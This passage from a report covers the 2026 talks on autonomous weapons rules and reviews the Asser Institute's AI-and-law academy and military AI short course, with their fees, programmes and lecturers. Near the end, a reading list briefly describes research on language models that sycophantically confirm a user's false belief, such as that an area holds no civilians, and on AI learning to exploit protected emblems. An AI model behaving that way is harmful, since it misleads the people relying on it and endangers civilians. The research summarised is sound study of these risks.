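The conference asked a group of government experts to draft an instrument without first deciding whether it will be binding, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The experts must also recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. This goes modestly beyond their previous task, which was to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). The states settled on "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate", conference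 president Julien Thöni said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed talks on a new protocol, with a draft due in 2027. The United States wanted a non-binding text, which it said would be easier to update and quicker to apply. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

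The experts had reached some agreement on substance before the conference. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that they adopted their report on 4 September. The report describes these weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), specified that a weapon can still qualify if an operator sets its target parameters, for example by telling it to attack any tank in a given valley.

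日本時事新聞 reported that the September description excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and the timing. It would not cover the strike on the van, because the commander chose both. If states keep this description, even a binding protocol might not cover decision-support systems, and commanders who use them would still depend on the general rules of IHL.

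The report does contain measures that would help in such a case. It calls for steps to counter biased data and people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It also calls for a responsible human chain of command, limits on the area and duration of an attack, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. States disagree on how much this adds to existing law. According to a UN transcript of the talks, Turkey insisted that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control.

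The experts will next meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027 and are due to report to the CCW's parties in 2028. Any one state can still block a binding protocol. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, and one of its committees voted 163 to 5 in October 2026 to urge the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Some observers want states to consider a process outside the CCW, but a treaty made that way would bind only the states that joined it.

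## Participants, cost and the courses available now

The Asser Institute launched the academy for three groups: researchers and advanced students, policy analysts and legal advisers, and people in industry interested in AI law. It kept this description almost unchanged until the last edition. Participants did not need a law degree, since the institute also invited students of political science, philosophy and computer science.

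The institute has published much less about who attended. In its report on the first edition, it counts over 25 participants from around the world. In a group that small, people should have had plenty of chances to question the lecturers. In 2018, the institute announced municipal scholarships for five students, who would have made up nearly a fifth of the group if they all came. The course pages for 2021 to 2024 offer students a lower fee but no scholarships.

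The Asser Institute does not seem to have published attendance figures for later editions or for the short course. Its annual report for 2025 lists 400 students on a free online programme in international criminal law but gives no number for the course on military AI. It is therefore unclear whether the academy grew or shrank, and whether most participants were students or working professionals.

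### Fees and other costs

The Asser Institute kept its 2019 fee for the second edition and returned to it in 2023, after two cheaper online editions. The institute's *Registration Information & Conditions 2025* lists the fee for the 2025 short course.

| Course | Days | Regular fee | Student fee | Regular fee per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy, 2019, 2020 and 2023 | 5 | €1,295 | €750 | €259 |
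| Academy, 2021 (online) | 6 | €895 | €495 | €149 |
| Academy, 2022 (online) | 5 | €895 | €495 | €179 |
| Academy, 2024 | 5 | €1,395 | €850 | €279 |
| Short course, 2025 | 2 | €950 | None advertised | €475 |
| Short course, 2026 | 2 | €1,095 | None advertised | €548 |

In 2023 the Asser Institute took €145 off the regular fee for people who registered early. In 2024 it took the same amount off for each member of a group of three or more from one organisation.

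The price per taught hour is a fairer comparison than the price per day because the days differed in length. The short course, for instance, starts with lunch on the first day. The 2022 online academy cost about €41 an hour, and the 2024 academy, which had 20 hours of sessions, cost about €70. The short course cost about €119 an hour in 2025 and €141 in 2026, when it was about twice as expensive as the last academy in 2024.

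The academy was better value only for people who wanted the whole week. Someone who needed only the teaching on military AI paid €1,395 in 2024 for about five hours on armed conflict, or €279 an hour. In 2026 they could have had nearly eight hours on the subject for €300 less.

The academy fee covered lectures, study materials, coffee and lunch, but not travel, accommodation, insurance or visas. The Asser Institute's *Registration Terms & Conditions* for 2024 estimated €90–150 a day for a hotel and €40 for an evening meal. A participant who arrived on Sunday and left on Friday needed five nights and, because the fee included an opening dinner, four evening meals, bringing the total to about €2,000–2,300 including the fee but not travel. The short course starts late enough on Thursday for many people to travel that morning and stay one night. At the same hotel prices, the 2026 edition cost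 roughly €1,200–1,250 before travel.

Students lost the most from the change of format. A master's student could attend five days for €850 in 2024, but in 2026 the Asser Institute advertised a single fee of €1,095 for two days.

Participants may also want to read the cancellation terms before they book travel. Under the 2025 terms, the institute could cancel the course for lack of participants with two weeks' notice, down from four weeks in 2024. It would refund the fee, but the terms do not mention flights or hotels. Participants could withdraw for a full refund within 14 days of paying. After that, they lost €250 if they cancelled at least four weeks before the start and the whole fee if they cancelled later.

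Everyone who completed the academy received a professional certificate. The Asser Institute's *Registration Terms and Conditions* (2022), which applied to the 2023 edition, required "successful attendance". The institute used the same wording in 2024 and 2025. Neither the terms nor the course pages mention an exam or university credits, so the certificate shows an employer that someone took the course, but not how much they learned. The Asser Institute and SIPRI jointly issued the certificate for the 2026 short course, which may help with employers in defence and arms control who know SIPRI better.

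### Evidence of quality

The institute published seven participant reviews on its course pages, all anonymous and favourable. Three are from 2020 and appear on the 2021 course page, the Asser Institute's *[Online winter academy] Artificial intelligence and international law*. Two of these reviewers praised the variety of people on the course, and one found the discussions more sophisticated than those elsewhere.

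The other four reviews are from 2021 and appear in the Asser Institute's *[Online winter academy 2022] Artificial intelligence and international law*. One reviewer found it useful to hear a computer programmer's perspective on the first day before turning to legal problems. Another wished the course were longer.

The Asser Institute (2023) reused the three reviews from 2020 under the heading "Reviews from previous editions" when it advertised the 2024 edition. It did not use the newer reviews from 2021. The 2020 reviews were nearly four years old by then, and the organisers had since changed much of the programme and many of the lecturers.

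The reviews are reasonable evidence that some participants enjoyed the course and valued its mix of disciplines, both in person and online. They do not show what the typical participant thought, because the institute chose which comments to print and, if the 2020 group was about as large as the first, its three reviewers were only about one in eight participants. None of the seven reviewers describes using the material at work, which an employer paying the fee would probably want to know about.

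There appears to be no independent evaluation of the academy and no public record of what its participants did next. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies posted a notice about the 2020 edition to publicise a lecture by its own researcher, Tim Sweijs, but the notice repeats the Asser Institute's description of the course almost word for word. A prospective participant would learn more by asking the institute for the names of a few past participants and contacting them.

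The lecturers' research and official experience are better evidence. They make it likely that the content was sound and up to date, though they do not guarantee good teaching.

The academy's price was also in line with that of at least one similar course. A five-day summer school on AI and global governance in Brussels cost €1,500 in June 2025, according to Summer Schools in Europe's *Artificial Intelligence And Global Governance*. The academy was probably worth the money for a lawyer or official who was new to AI and whose employer paid. It was harder to justify for a student from abroad, who had to pay for a week's accommodation on top of an €850 fee and received no credits.

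### The two-day short course

Marta Bo led the 2025 short course, which was open to policymakers, legal advisers, diplomats and others interested in military AI, according to SIPRI. For 2026 the institute also invited academics, civil society organisations and companies, and said anyone could attend. It did not ask for legal or technical qualifications in either year.

The course had seven modules in 2025, according to the Asser Institute's timetable, *Short course*, and nine in 2026, according to its *Short Course*.

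| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI systems | 90 min: Jonathan Kwik, Jessica Dorsey, Marta Bo | 45 min: Kwik |
| Technical session | – | 45 min: Clara Maathuis |
| Targeting case study | – | 60 min: Dorsey |
| Rules on attacks | 60 min: Marten Zwanenburg, Taylor Woodcock | 60 min: Zwanenburg, Woodcock |
| Legal review | 60 min: Klaudia Klonowska | 60 min: Robert Oostendorp |
| Accountability | 60 min: Erman Acar, Bo | 60 min: Bo |
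| Current policy processes | 90 min: Laura Bruun | 45 min: Bruun |
| Treaty negotiations | 60 min: Jeroen van den Boogaard | 45 min: van den Boogaard |
| Ethics | 60 min: Alexander Blanchard | 45 min: Blanchard |
| Closing discussion | 90 min | 60 min |

In 2026, the organisers moved an hour from diplomacy to the technology and its military use. Policy processes and treaty negotiations went from 150 minutes to 90, while the first three subjects in the table together went from 90 to 150. Dorsey's new case study was on the joint targeting cycle, the sequence in which armed forces set objectives, select targets, assign weapons and assess the results. The cycle is useful for teaching the subject because AI can affect decisions at any of these stages, including those long before a commander approves an attack.

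Two changes of lecturer also made the course more practical. Klonowska, an Asser researcher, taught legal review in 2025. Oostendorp of the Dutch Ministry of Defence taught it in 2026, so participants could question someone from a ministry that has to review weapons itself. Van den Boogaard, who works for the Dutch foreign ministry, taught the session on negotiations in both years. Maathuis of the Open University taught the new technical session, and Acar, who had taught explainability in 2025, was no longer on the timetable.

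The new programme's drawback is its fast pace. Five of the nine modules lasted only 45 minutes, and the closing discussion was half an hour shorter than the year before. The academy's reviewers had particularly liked the discussions, so cutting that time may be a loss.

The Asser Institute included human rights law in an outline of the course published before the 2026 dates were final, but the later description names only IHL and the rules on responsibility. No module in either year has human rights in its title. The course also omits the academy's civilian subjects, such as online speech and the Council of Europe treaty.

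### Choosing a course now

The short course is the obvious choice for someone who works on military AI. The Asser Institute has not yet announced dates for 2027, but both editions so far took place on a Thursday and Friday in the second half of May, so a similar date is likely. The fee rose by 15% between 2025 and 2026 and could rise again. It is already higher than the €995 the institute charged for another two-day course in December 2026, the Asser Institute's *[Short course] Countering hybrid threats*.

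People who want the academy's breadth have to look elsewhere. The Global Governance Institute has scheduled the third edition of its Brussels summer school for 7–11 June 2027. The programme covers topics from ethics to geopolitics and includes visits to institutions. It is more about governance than law, so it suits a policy adviser better than a lawyer who needs to apply specific rules. The fee was €1,500 in 2025 and may differ in 2027. Venice International University's seminar on international law and AI is closer to the academy in subject, but applicants would need to ask the university when it will next run.

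The short course spends an hour on legal reviews of weapons, which is not enough for anyone who has to carry them out. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL) in Sanremo, Italy, teaches IHL to military and civilian staff. Its *Specialised Courses on IHL* lists a fee of €1,100 for a one-week course in English that had a registration deadline of 13 October 2025. The specialised courses cover different subjects, so applicants will need to ask the institute's military department which one deals with weapons reviews and when it will next run.

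Self-study costs little or nothing, and the academy's public timetables can serve as a syllabus. The 2022 page is the most convenient because it lists the titles and lecturers of all 17 sessions, so a reader can look up what each lecturer has written on the subject. Beginners may prefer to start with the report on the 2019 edition, which summarises the lectures, though its legal definitions are worth checking against another source.

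For military AI, the lecturers' recent publications are more useful than old timetables. The Asser Institute describes several from 2025 in its annual report:

- **Bias:** Bo and Bruun's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* examines how bias in a system can lead to unlawful targeting, and how testing and oversight can reduce the risk.
- **Agreeable assistants:** Kwik's *Digital Yes-Men* is about language models that tend to agree with their users. Such a model might confirm an officer's belief that an area is clear of civilians when it is not.
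- **Military orders:** Kwik's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence* explains how armed forces can use rules of engagement and internal directives to limit what AI does.
- **Protected signs:** In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, Kwik and Alexander Wiese consider whether a system could learn to exploit emblems and other signs that the law protects.

Public events can provide some of the contact with people from other fields that the academy's reviewers valued and that reading alone does not offer. The Asser Institute's *[Conference] AI across security domains*, a free one-day event on 1 April 2026, covered policing and border management as well as war. The Asser Institute's *[Public event] Who builds the war machine* (2026) announced a panel in Amsterdam on 1 December about the responsibility of companies that supply military AI. The institute organised 22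 public events across all its subjects in 2025 and put recordings of several online.
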